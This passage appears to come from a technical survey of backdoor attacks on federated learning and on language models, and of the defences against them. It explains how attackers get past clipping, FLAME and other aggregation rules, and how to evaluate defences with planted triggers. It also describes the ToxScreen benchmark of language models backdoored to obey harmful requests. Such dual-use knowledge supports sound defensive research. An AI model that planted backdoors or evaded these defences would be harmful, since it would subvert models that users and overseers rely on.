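Convergence proofs do not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoor hardly changes the average loss on honest data. The attackers' updates can also be hard to distinguish from the ordinary variation between participants' updates.

Suppose 27 honest participants and three attackers send values for a parameter that matters only for triggered inputs. The honest values follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation $s$, and the attackers all send large positive values. On average, this shifts the median of the 30 values to about $0.14s$ above zero. The median's random error is larger, about $0.24s$, so no single round looks suspicious. But over 100 rounds, the shift adds up to about $14s$, while the random errors largely cancel and total about $2.4s$.

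The total change that a backdoor requires may also be small. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, consider a set of inputs that a network would misclassify after changes of size at most $\epsilon$. They prove that an attacker can cause the same errors on the unaltered inputs, without affecting the other examples, by changing one layer's weights by at most

$$\epsilon\,\frac{\sqrt{|D_{\text{target}}|}}{\rho},$$

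where $|D_{\text{target}}|$ is the number of targeted inputs and $\rho$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of that layer's activations. The fewer inputs the attacker targets, the smaller the limit. The proof needs a layer with at least as many neurons as there are examples, which is unrealistic for a full training set, so it explains the danger better than it measures it.

### Clipping and weak noise

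A simple remedy is to shorten every update $u_k$ that exceeds a length $M$, average the results and add some Gaussian noise:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{u_k}{\max\big(1,\lVert u_k\rVert_2/M\big)}+\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

Clipping prevents a single participant from replacing the joint model in one round, since that takes an update many times the normal length.

In *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) tested clipping updates to a maximum length, using digits handwritten by 3,383 people, with 30 participants in each round. The attackers wanted the model to read certain people's sevens as ones, and they knew the clipping limit. In most rounds, at least 90% of honest updates had a length below 2. With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 stopped the backdoor and barely affected normal accuracy. A limit of 5 was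 too loose on its own, but worked better with a little added noise.

Sun and colleagues compared attacker shares of 3.3% and 0.33%, which correspond to one attacker in every round and one in every tenth round. They concluded that attacks become less successful once attackers make up less than 1% of participants. The backdoor was also harder to plant when it targeted more people's handwriting. Honest participants in these tests could hold correctly labelled sevens from the targeted writers, so their training counteracted the backdoor.

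### Rare inputs are harder to protect

Honest participants can't correct errors on inputs they never see. Wang and colleagues therefore chose inputs missing from the ordinary training data, such as Southwest Airlines planes labelled "truck" and positive tweets about a Greek film director labelled "negative". They could plant such backdoors across five image and text tasks when 0.5% to 1% of participants were attackers.

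With one attack every ten rounds, attackers who controlled their own training and kept their updates within suitable limits got past clipping, weak noise, Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Krum strengthened the attack because it keeps only one update and sometimes chose the attacker's, discarding all the honest ones. Attackers who altered only their data did worse. On CIFAR-10, Krum and Multi-Krum stopped them, but clipping and the geometric median did not.

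The attacks weakened when Wang and colleagues gave honest participants some of the rare images with correct labels, but they remained fairly strong even when honest participants held half of these images. The team also varied how often it attacked, from every round to one round in a hundred. Less frequent attacks took longer to plant the backdoor but still succeeded if training went on long enough. The paper does not mention a defence in those runs.

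These results are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues, whose honest participants had examples that counteracted the attack. Honest participants have no such examples against an artificial trigger, because none of their pictures contain the attacker's plus sign. In the clothing experiment, clipping and noise left the attack success rate at 100%, though a tenth of the participants were attackers, far more than in the tests where clipping worked.

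Stricter rules can also exclude honest participants with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest participants correctly labelled images of Southwest planes, and Krum never selected any of their updates. Adding enough noise to weaken the backdoor reduced accuracy on Southwest planes more than on other planes.

### How many attackers are realistic

Many papers assume that attackers control 10% or more of participants. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, point out that Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker would need 250 million devices to control a quarter of them. They consider much lower shares practical, such as 0.1% for attackers who alter data and 0.01% for attackers who control the updates. For Gboard, those attackers would still need a million devices and 100,000 devices, respectively.

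At these shares, the attacks reduced accuracy only modestly, even with plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 86.6% to 85.1% with altered data and to 82.9% with altered updates. The drop was larger on one handwriting dataset, from 83.4% to 73.4% with altered updates. With a robust rule or clipping, an attacker share of 1% usually reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

These attacks all aimed to reduce overall accuracy, which honest updates counteract, so the results do not show that backdoors would fail at the same shares.

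A low share of attackers should still make backdoors harder to plant. If 0.1% of the population are attackers and a server picks 100 participants per round, about one round in ten includes an attacker. Wang and colleagues used the same attack frequency in their main tests, but on CIFAR-10 their attacker was one of only ten participants in the round. Among 100 participants, the same clipped update would have a tenth of the influence on the average. None of the researchers in this exchange tested whether longer training would make up for the smaller influence.

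In a federation of 20 hospitals, a single compromised member is 5% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely because the members have contracts and professionally maintained software. This is a reasonable argument that attacks will be rare, but it doesn't protect a federation that is attacked.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Clipping and strong enough noise can also make training differentially private. The limits $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, introduced earlier for altered training data, then apply to everything that one participant contributes over all rounds. Applying them once for each of $k$ attackers gives

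$$\Pr[A(D')\in B]\;\le\; e^{k\epsilon}\Pr[A(D)\in B]+\delta\,\frac{e^{k\epsilon}-1}{e^{\epsilon}-1},$$

where $A$ is the whole training process, $D$ and $D'$ are the honest and poisoned data, and $B$ is any set of possible models.

Let $B$ contain the models that label a particular triggered frog "airplane", and suppose honest training produces such a model 1% of the time. If $\epsilon=1$ and $\delta$ is negligible, one attacker can raise that probability to at most 2.7%, and three attackers can raise it to at most 20%. For five attackers the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Lowering $\epsilon$ to 0.1 would limit even ten attackers to 2.7%, but it requires much more noise.

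The guarantee covers every trigger and every possible update, so it is far broader than a test against known attacks, but the noise it requires reduces accuracy. Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) argue in *FLAME* that a straightforward use of such noise severely damages the model's normal performance. Sun and colleagues deliberately added less noise than useful privacy requires. They chose the amount by experiment, so their defence has no comparable guarantee.

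### A certificate for the joint model

*CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021) certifies individual predictions instead of the whole training process. In every round, the server averages the updates, clips the model by scaling it down if its norm exceeds a limit $\rho$, and adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each parameter. After the last round, it clips the model once more without adding noise. For predictions, it takes a vote among 1,000 noisy copies of this model, whereas RAB has to train every voting model separately.

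The certificate assumes that all $R$ attackers act together in a single round. If they are alike, it covers any trigger of norm less than

$$\frac{\sigma}{R\,c\,L}\sqrt{\frac{-\log\!\big(1-(\sqrt{p_A}-\sqrt{p_B})^2\big)}{2\prod_t\big(2\Phi(\rho/\sigma)-1\big)}}.$$

Here $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the vote shares of the winner and runner-up, and $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change with the input. The product has one factor for each round after the attack. Each attacker's strength, $c$, is the product of its weight in the average, the factor by which it enlarges its update, its number of local training steps, its learning rate, and the poisoned share of its data.

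If one of 100 equal participants is an attacker that enlarges its update tenfold, trains for ten steps at a learning rate of 0.01 and poisons a tenth of its data, then $c=0.001$. With $\sigma=0.01$, $\rho=10$ and a vote of 70% to 10%, the formula for a simple linear classifier covers triggers with a norm of up to about 0.36. Two such attackers would halve that limit. The white square's norm of up to 5.2 is far above both limits.

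In theory, honest training after the attack helps, because every factor in the product is below 1. Xie and colleagues note that the certified norm would grow without limit as rounds continue. But in the example $\rho/\sigma$ is 1,000, which puts each factor so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. Lowering $\rho/\sigma$ to 3 would reduce the factor to 0.997, but the noise would then overwhelm the model. For a linear digit classifier with 7,850 parameters, the noise vector would be about 30 times as long as the longest parameter vector that clipping allows.

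The proof also requires a convex loss, which neural networks do not have, and the experiments used only linear classifiers. The proof's value for $L$ assumes the training labels stay the same, so the certificates in the experiments cover the trigger pattern but not the false labels that usually come with it.

CRFL can run on neural networks without the certificate, but Shejwalkar and colleagues report that it then reached only 64.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging. *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (2023) tested CRFL against a newer attack. Adding enough noise to stop the attack in most rounds reduced the model's accuracy on the main task by nearly half.

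### Reversing parameters on which participants disagree

The defence that Ozdayi and colleagues propose, the robust learning rate, looks at the signs of the updates. For parameter $j$, the server uses the learning rate

$$\gamma_j=\begin{cases}\gamma & \text{if } \big|\sum_k \operatorname{sgn}(u_{k,j})\big|\ge h,\\ -\gamma & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

so it moves the parameter in the usual direction only if enough participants agree on that direction.

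Suppose there are eight honest participants and two attackers, and $h=4$. On a parameter that matters only for triggered inputs, four honest participants push up, four push down, and both attackers push up. The signs add up to 2, which is below $h$, so the server moves the parameter against the average. If all eight honest participants agree and the attackers oppose them, the signs add up to 6, which is above $h$, and training proceeds normally.

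The table shows attack success and clean accuracy, in percent, when a tenth of the participants are attackers. The clothing data are spread evenly across participants, while the handwriting data come from 3,383 people with different styles.

| Method | Clothing: attack success | Clothing: accuracy | Handwriting: attack success | Handwriting: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | 100 | 93.4 | 99.3 | 98.5 |
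| Clipping and noise | 100 | 93.2 | 99.2 | 98.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 100 | 92.8 | 82.3 | 96.3 |
| Robust learning rate | 0 | 92.9 | 0 | 95.2 |

Accuracy falls more on the handwriting data, probably because honest participants disagree about more parameters and the server reverses those too. The loss also grows with the assumed number of attackers, since the threshold has to exceed that number. When 40% of participants were attackers on the clothing data, the backdoor still never worked, but accuracy fell to 82.5%.

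A server can remove an existing backdoor by switching the defence on late in training. On the clothing data, the attack succeeded every time when the defence was switched on in round 41, but its success rate was zero by round 124. The result depends heavily on the threshold $h$. On the handwriting data, late use with $h=7$ reduced attack success from 99% to 2%, but it climbed back to 45% by round 500. With $h=8$, it ended at 1.4%. A server that doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so it can't tell which threshold is right.

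Ozdayi and colleagues also prove a convergence result, but it contains an error term that does not shrink with more rounds, and it does not cover backdoors. They report 98.7% attack success against the defended model in one extra test, which uses a copyright sign as the trigger. This figure may be a misprint, since they report zero or close to it for runs with slightly different settings.

### Clustering before clipping

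FLAME, the defence by Nguyen and colleagues, tries to reduce the amount of noise needed by first removing the most unusual models. It assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. In each round, the server does the following:

1. Measures the angle between every pair of participants' models $W_i$ and $W_j$ by the cosine distance
$$c_{ij}=1-\frac{W_i\cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert},$$
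groups the models with a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN, and discards those outside the main group.
2. Clips the remaining updates to the median length $S$, multiplying each update $u_i$ by $\min(1,S/\lVert u_i\rVert)$.
3. Averages the results and adds Gaussian noise, at a level based on a bound derived from differential privacy.

HDBSCAN determines the number of groups itself. If the number were fixed, an attacker could plant several different backdoors at once so that at least one poisoned model was grouped with benign ones. Nguyen and colleagues don't expect clustering to find every poisoned model, so they use clipping and noise to deal with those that look normal. They report that FLAME removed backdoors from image classification, word prediction and intrusion detection models with a negligible effect on normal performance.

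A stronger attacker that knows the defence and sees all honest updates before sending any of its own can still get past FLAME. In *Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two such attackers among 20 participants achieved a 56% success rate on CIFAR-10, and eight achieved 98%. FLAME held up better on handwritten digits, where breaking it took eight attackers. Few real attackers could see every honest update, so these figures show how much FLAME can guarantee rather than how often it would fail in practice.

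### Adding trusted data

Some well-known federated defences need clean examples, so a defender who has none cannot use them. In FLTrust, the server trains on its own small trusted dataset and gives a participant's update less weight the more its direction differs from that of the server's own update. BaFFLe uses participants' data instead, so the server needs none. Selected participants test each new model on their own examples, look for unusual changes in its errors, and vote on whether to accept it. This works only if enough of the voters are honest.

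Fenaux and colleagues use trusted, clean data to remove backdoors that aggregation misses. They describe a backdoor by $\delta$, the distance between the average honest update and the average poisoned one. Their "anvil" detects or limits unusual updates and works best when $\delta$ is large. Their "hammer" fine-tunes the combined model on the clean data and works best when $\delta$ is small, because a weak backdoor takes less retraining to remove. If the anvil stops every attack above $\delta_1$ and the hammer removes every backdoor below $\delta_2$, an attack can succeed only if its $\delta$ lies between $\delta_2$ and $\delta_1$. They conjecture that the right pair of defences eliminates this gap.

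The table gives their results on CIFAR-10 with the same strong attacker. A defence counts as broken when the attack succeeds more than half the time. Each cell shows the fewest attackers out of 20 that broke the defence, then attack success and clean accuracy in percent. Multi-Metrics combines three measures of distance between updates, and median of means averages random groups of updates before taking the median.

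| First defence | Alone | With fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1 (97.3, 78.9) | Not broken by 8 (26.9, 76.0) |
| FLAME | 2 (55.6, 82.2) | Not broken by 8 (13.7, 74.9) |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 (98.9, 76.2) | Not broken by 8 (35.5, 79.6) |
| Clipping | 1 (90.5, 87.9) | 4 (67.9, 83.5) |
| Median of means | 2 (99.8, 83.5) | 2 (84.7, 79.1) |

The combination with Multi-Metrics counts as unbroken even though more than a third of the attacks still succeeded. Median of means is also a problem for the theory, because the attackers defeated that rule by sending very large updates, which an anvil should stop. A rule can limit the influence of a large update without removing it, and a single distance can't describe the direction in which an update pushes the model.

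Fine-tuning used 2,000 clean images, 4% of the training set. An average participant held slightly more than that, so one trusted participant could supply the data. A server with no trusted participant could not use the method.

Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026), in *SCRUB-FL*, reduce the need for clean data by having participants describe suspicious examples. Each participant runs spectral scoring and activation clustering on its own data and trains a small image generator on the examples they flag. The server averages the generators and, after training, uses the result to produce artificial suspicious images $\mathcal{X}_g$. It then retrains the joint model with the loss

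$$\mathcal{L}=3\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in\mathcal{X}_g}\big[H(f(x),\mathbf{u})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{X}_{\text{ref}}}\big[H(f(x),y)\big],$$

where $H$ is cross-entropy, $\mathbf{u}$ gives every class the same probability, and $\mathcal{X}_{\text{ref}}$ is a small set of clean labelled images. The first term makes the model uncertain about suspicious images, and the second preserves its normal accuracy.

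Wehbi and colleagues report attack success rates as low as 3.88% with accuracy above 91% on CIFAR-10 and German road signs, with up to 40% of participants malicious. They assume that attackers poison their data but otherwise follow the protocol, including the generator training, whereas a Byzantine participant could send a useless generator. Honest participants will also train their generators partly on ordinary images, because activation clustering flags some images even in clean data.

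### Working with secure aggregation

Under secure aggregation, the server can access only the sum of the updates, so it cannot run Krum or FLAME. Even clipping needs the length of each update. The table shows what each defence requires.

| Defence | What the server needs from participants | Trusted clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping and noise | The sum, and assurance that each update is within the limit | None |
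| CRFL | The sum | None |
| Robust learning rate | The sum, and the sum of the signs for each parameter | None |
| FLAME | Angles between individual models, and lengths of updates | None |
| FLTrust | The direction and length of each update | At the server |
| BaFFLe | The sum, and votes on the new model | At participants |
| Hammer and Anvil | Whatever its first defence needs | At the server |
| SCRUB-FL | The sum, and the sum of the generators | A small set at the server |

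Participants can clip their own updates, but an attacker would not do so voluntarily. To enforce clipping, Sun and colleagues suggest range proofs, which show cryptographically that a hidden number lies within a given range. In 2019 they considered efficient range proofs an open research problem, but Fenaux and colleagues now describe clipping with such proofs as efficient. For FLAME, Nguyen and colleagues designed a secure multi-party computation, in which several parties jointly run the clustering and clipping without any of them seeing an individual update.

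The robust learning rate needs only the sum of the updates and the sum of their signs, so a server could in principle run secure aggregation twice, once for each. A Byzantine participant could then report signs that do not match its update, so the server would also need a proof that they match.

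## Checking whether the defence worked

A defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot measure how often the attacker's backdoor still works. Accuracy on the ordinary test set can also be misleading, because the test set usually comes from the same source as the training data and may be poisoned too. Suppose an attacker poisoned 1% of an image collection before the defender set aside 10,000 images for testing. About 100 of the test images have a white square and the false label "airplane". A backdoored model predicts nearly all of these false labels and a model without the backdoor predicts hardly any, so removing the backdoor appears to lower accuracy by about a percentage point.

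Checking a few hundred test labels by hand corrects most of this bias, though *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) points out that people can miss clean-label poison.

### Planting test triggers

The defender can measure how the defence copes with triggers they have planted themselves:

1. Set aside test images, and copy the rest of the data.
2. Choose one kind of trigger, a target label and a number of examples, and plant them in the copy.
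3. Train on the copy without any defence, and confirm that the planted backdoor works.
4. Run the whole pipeline on the same copy, from the first filter to the finished model.
5. Add the trigger to test images from other classes and measure attack success. Also measure clean accuracy, overall and for rare groups, and count the discarded examples.
6. Repeat with other triggers, other numbers of examples (including zero) and other random seeds.
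7. Train the final model on the original data, without the planted examples.

For images, the defender can plant triggers such as a patch, a faint blend and a warp, as well as clean-label and label-only attacks. Suitable triggers for text include a rare word, a sentence, a writing style and a topic. A filter that assumes a budget of 500 poisoned examples needs a larger budget once the defender plants more, because the original data may already contain 500. In federated learning, volunteers can plant triggers in their own data during a trial run.

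Without the third step, a useless defence can look perfect. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) describes small add-ons to a language model, each trained with 0 to 50 poisoned examples and tested with 21 prefixes, including the real trigger. The most effective prefix worked 2% of the time with zero or five poisoned examples, 53% of the time with 20, and every time with 25. Planting only five examples would therefore not have tested a defence, because they did not create a working backdoor.

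Defenders need to measure accuracy on rare groups separately, because a large drop there can barely change overall accuracy. If accuracy on 100 unusual test images falls from 90% to 40%, accuracy on all 10,000 falls by only half a point. The defender can also estimate how many clean examples the filter removed. If the defender planted 500 poisoned images as a test and the attacker added at most 500 more, a filter that discards 7,500 images has removed at least 6,500 clean ones.

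How a backdoor was planted can affect whether a detector finds it. *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (Yan, Mo and colleagues, 2024) tested three detectors on text classifiers backdoored with different poison rates, learning rates and training lengths. On one hate-speech dataset, one detector's accuracy fell from 100% to 0% when these settings changed. An attacker who only poisons data cannot choose the learning rate, but the defender's choice still affects how strongly the model learns the trigger. The test runs should therefore use the same training settings as the final run.

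In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) describe a similar effect in a US intelligence research programme. They trained simple classifiers on language models' internal activations to recognise when a known backdoor was active. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers averaged 0.998 when the poisoned data had put the attacker's text right after the trigger, but 0.865 when that text could appear anywhere later.

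The defender should also plant an attack designed to violate the defence's main assumption. For example, poisoned examples whose representations overlap with clean ones would test a filter that uses representations, and a trigger that the network learns slowly would test a method that isolates quickly learned examples. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that only about 58% considered an attacker who knows the defence.

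### What the results support

| Result | What the defender can conclude |
|---|---|
| The planted backdoor fails even without the defence | Nothing about the defence |
| It works without the defence and fails with it in every run | The defence stops this kind of trigger, at this number of examples, on these data |
| It survives in some runs or at some poison rates | The defence is unreliable against this kind of trigger |
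| It survives in every run | The defence's assumption is wrong for this kind of trigger |
| Accuracy falls when nothing is planted | The defence has this cost even if the data are clean |

Removing triggers that the defender planted as a test doesn't show that the defence works on other kinds of trigger. For example, a filter that removes every corner patch may still miss a trigger such as a writing style or a pair of glasses.

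A few successful runs are also weak evidence that a defence works reliably. Abad and colleagues repeated one experiment ten times for each defence. Attack success varied widely for more than half of the defences, while clean accuracy mostly stayed stable. Even if a defence succeeds in all ten runs, the defender can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 26%, since $1-0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.26$.

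A low attack success rate is not necessarily safe. Reese and colleagues note that a weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try many times. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, there is a 92% chance that at least one of 50 attempts will work.

Certificates cover even triggers that nobody thought to test, but only within the limits they state for the attack. *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020) shows that poisoned training data can greatly reduce how large a change to a test input a certificate covers.

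Average certified accuracy gives no guarantee for an input without a certificate. If half of the test images are certified against nine changes, a single change might alter the prediction for any of the others. The defender can compute a certificate without knowing the input's true label, so the system can check each input in use and refer uncertified ones to a person.

### Comparisons on equal terms

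*BackdoorBench* covers 11,492 combinations of attack and defence, using four image datasets, four networks and five poison rates from 0.1% to 10%. Filters such as spectral signatures and activation clustering usually let more attacks through as the poison rate rose. Fine-tuning on clean data often did worst at intermediate rates, so testing only the highest and lowest rates could miss the worst case.

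Against Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, anti-backdoor learning isolated 500 images. None of them were poisoned when the poisoning rate was 5%, but all of them were at 10%, where every image in the target class is poisoned. Xu and colleagues got a much better result at 5% with the same defence and attack, so the outcome also depends on the settings. *BackdoorBench* also found that networks sometimes learned a small patch more slowly than clean images, probably because random cropping and flipping disrupted the patch. This contradicts the isolation step's assumption that networks learn poisoned images faster.

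Abad and colleagues ran a newer comparison, with over 3,000 experiments on handwritten digits, CIFAR-100 and the full ImageNet. They used the default settings from each defence's published code, and they say this probably underestimates several of the defences. The table shows average results on CIFAR-100, in percent. Metasift is the method from *How to Sift Out a Clean Data Subset*.

| Defence | Attack success, 0.5% poison | Attack success, 5% | Attack success, 20% | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, 20% poison |
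|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 41.4 | 79.6 | 95.3 | 69.1 | 46.5 |
| Compatibility clustering | 55.9 | 80.0 | 95.1 | 69.2 | 63.9 |
| Metasift | 8.3 | 47.5 | 68.3 | 12.6 | 9.1 |

Compatibility clustering did very well in two studies, but in a later one even the simple BadNets patch still succeeded against it 93.8% of the time. In that later study, Metasift ruined accuracy on CIFAR-100 but was the only defence that worked on ImageNet, with attack success of at most 1% and clean accuracy of roughly 66% to 80%. A defender should therefore test defences on their own data and network before relying on a published ranking.

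In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers were a single word, a phrase, a group of related names, a slang style and any mention of a particular person. The attacks made models obey harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, or write negatively, either in general or about that person. Each configuration had a matching model trained without the poisoned examples. The defender has the finished model and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data.

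Three gradient-based trigger searches never found the planted trigger, but found strings that made the models misbehave in general. A simpler method tried about 24,000 random tokens and the planted trigger, one at a time, and ranked them by attack success. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17. A real defender would do worse whenever their list didn't include the trigger.

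For some models, ranking first was also weak evidence that a candidate was the real trigger. In one safety classifier, 97% of random tokens changed the label from unsafe to safe. A model with a trigger based on Joe Biden's names also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with success rates of up to 97%, so the search could identify the topic but not the exact trigger. To find a trigger that was the mention of a person, a defender had to suspect that person already.

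To separate planted triggers from other harmful strings, Hughes and colleagues measured how an input affects the link between a behaviour and the model's weights. Let $B$ be the strength of an internal signal for a behaviour such as refusal, $\theta$ the weights and $x$ the input. For each candidate string $c$ they computed

$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(x_c)}{\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)},\qquad \sigma_1=\left\lVert\frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\right\rVert_{\text{op}},$$

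where $x_c$ contains the string, $x_\varnothing$ does not, and the norm is the matrix's largest singular value. Keeping only strings with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false alarms and kept nearly all the planted triggers.

The backdoored models also scored up to ten points differently from their clean counterparts on a test of truthfulness, while other abilities barely changed. This difference is hard to use as a check, since a defender without clean data can't train the clean counterpart.

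### Combining defences

Reese and colleagues advise using several safeguards, because none is sufficient alone. The natural order is to filter the data, train in a way that resists the remaining poison, and then certify predictions or, in federated learning, aggregate updates robustly. However, one step can undermine the next, so the defender has to test the combination as well as each part. For example, if a filter removes 450 of 500 poisoned images, only 50 remain. If anti-backdoor learning then isolates about 500 images, at least 450 of them are clean, and unlearning those damages the model.

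Filtering before partition voting can void the certificate. Most filters decide whether to remove an example by comparing it with the rest of the data, so one poisoned example can change which others they remove. The vote of 140 to 60 among 250 models, for example, tolerates at most 40 changes. Suppose one poisoned image tilts the direction that the spectral filter examines, so that the filter removes 30 clean images it would have kept and keeps 30 it would have removed. The filtered data then differ in 61 images, counting the poisoned one, and these could be in 61 different parts, more than the vote tolerates.

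Let $T$ be the clean dataset, $U$ the poisoned one and $F$ the filter, and let $\ominus$ denote the examples that are in one set but not the other. The certificate $\bar\rho$ limits the size of $F(T)\ominus F(U)$, while the attacker's budget limits the size of $T\ominus U$. If a proof shows that

$$|F(T)\ominus F(U)|\le L\,|T\ominus U|,$$

the certificate still covers $\lfloor\bar\rho/L\rfloor$ changes to the original data. For filters that compare examples with one another, $L$ may be large or unknown.

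Attackers can exploit this dependence. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) reports an attack on a handwritten-digit classifier that used 30% poisoned data to corrupt the outlier filter. The error rate reached 40%, whereas it was guaranteed to be at most 7% with a filter that the attacker could not influence.

Filtering inside each part avoids the problem. The defender assigns examples to parts by their hash, then runs a separate filter on each part and trains a model on what remains. The proof by Levine and Feizi allows any deterministic training procedure, and the filter counts as part of that procedure, so one inserted or deleted example still affects only one model.

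Each part's filter must not depend on the other parts. Levine and Feizi corrected an error of this kind in existing code, which rescaled the images using averages from the whole training set, by calculating the averages separately for each part. Features learned from all the images would also link the parts, so the version of partition voting that shares these features certifies only against false labels.

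Filtering each part separately leaves each filter with very little data. In the running example, each of the 250 parts would have about 22 images labelled "airplane", two of them with the white square, which is too few for reliable outlier statistics. Even a filter that works well increases the certificate only by widening the vote margin.

A filter can safely run on the whole dataset if it applies a fixed rule to each example regardless of the other examples, because then $L=1$. GradSentry's entropy score would meet this condition with a fixed cut-off and a starting model that the attacker cannot influence, but not with a cut-off that depends on all the scores. In federated learning, participants can filter their own data without weakening the aggregation guarantee, because that guarantee is measured in participants rather than examples.

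### Assumptions, costs and signs of failure

The table lists what the defender can watch for in the planted tests and during training. The figure for the compute needed to bound the training run comes from Sosnin and colleagues and applies to the simplest case.

| Family | What the defender must assume | Cost | First sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Poisoned examples stand out by the chosen score; often a known budget | Extra training runs; clean examples, often unusual ones | Planted examples score like clean ones |
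| Training that resists the trigger | The network learns the trigger unusually fast, or the false label conflicts with the image | From little extra time to many hours; usually a few points of accuracy | The suspect group contains few planted examples |
| Adversarial training | The permitted changes can disrupt the trigger | About six times the computation with five steps; often ten points of accuracy or more | Planted attacks succeed more often as the permitted changes grow |
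| Smoothing with noise | A small total change to the images, and no false labels (for RAB) | Hundreds or thousands of training runs | Even a unanimous vote does not cover the planted trigger |
| Partition voting | Few changed examples, and a trigger that does not work on clean models | Many models, each with less data; lower accuracy | Vote margins are smaller than twice the budget |
| Bounding the training run | A limited number or size of changes, and a small model | About four times ordinary training | The parameter limits become too wide to certify anything |
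| Robust aggregation | Attackers are a minority in every round, and honest updates are similar | Accuracy for participants with unusual data | The rule keeps rejecting the same honest volunteers |
| Further federated limits | Few attackers, or honest updates that counteract or disagree with theirs | Accuracy, and sometimes access to individual updates | A planted backdoor grows stronger over many rounds |
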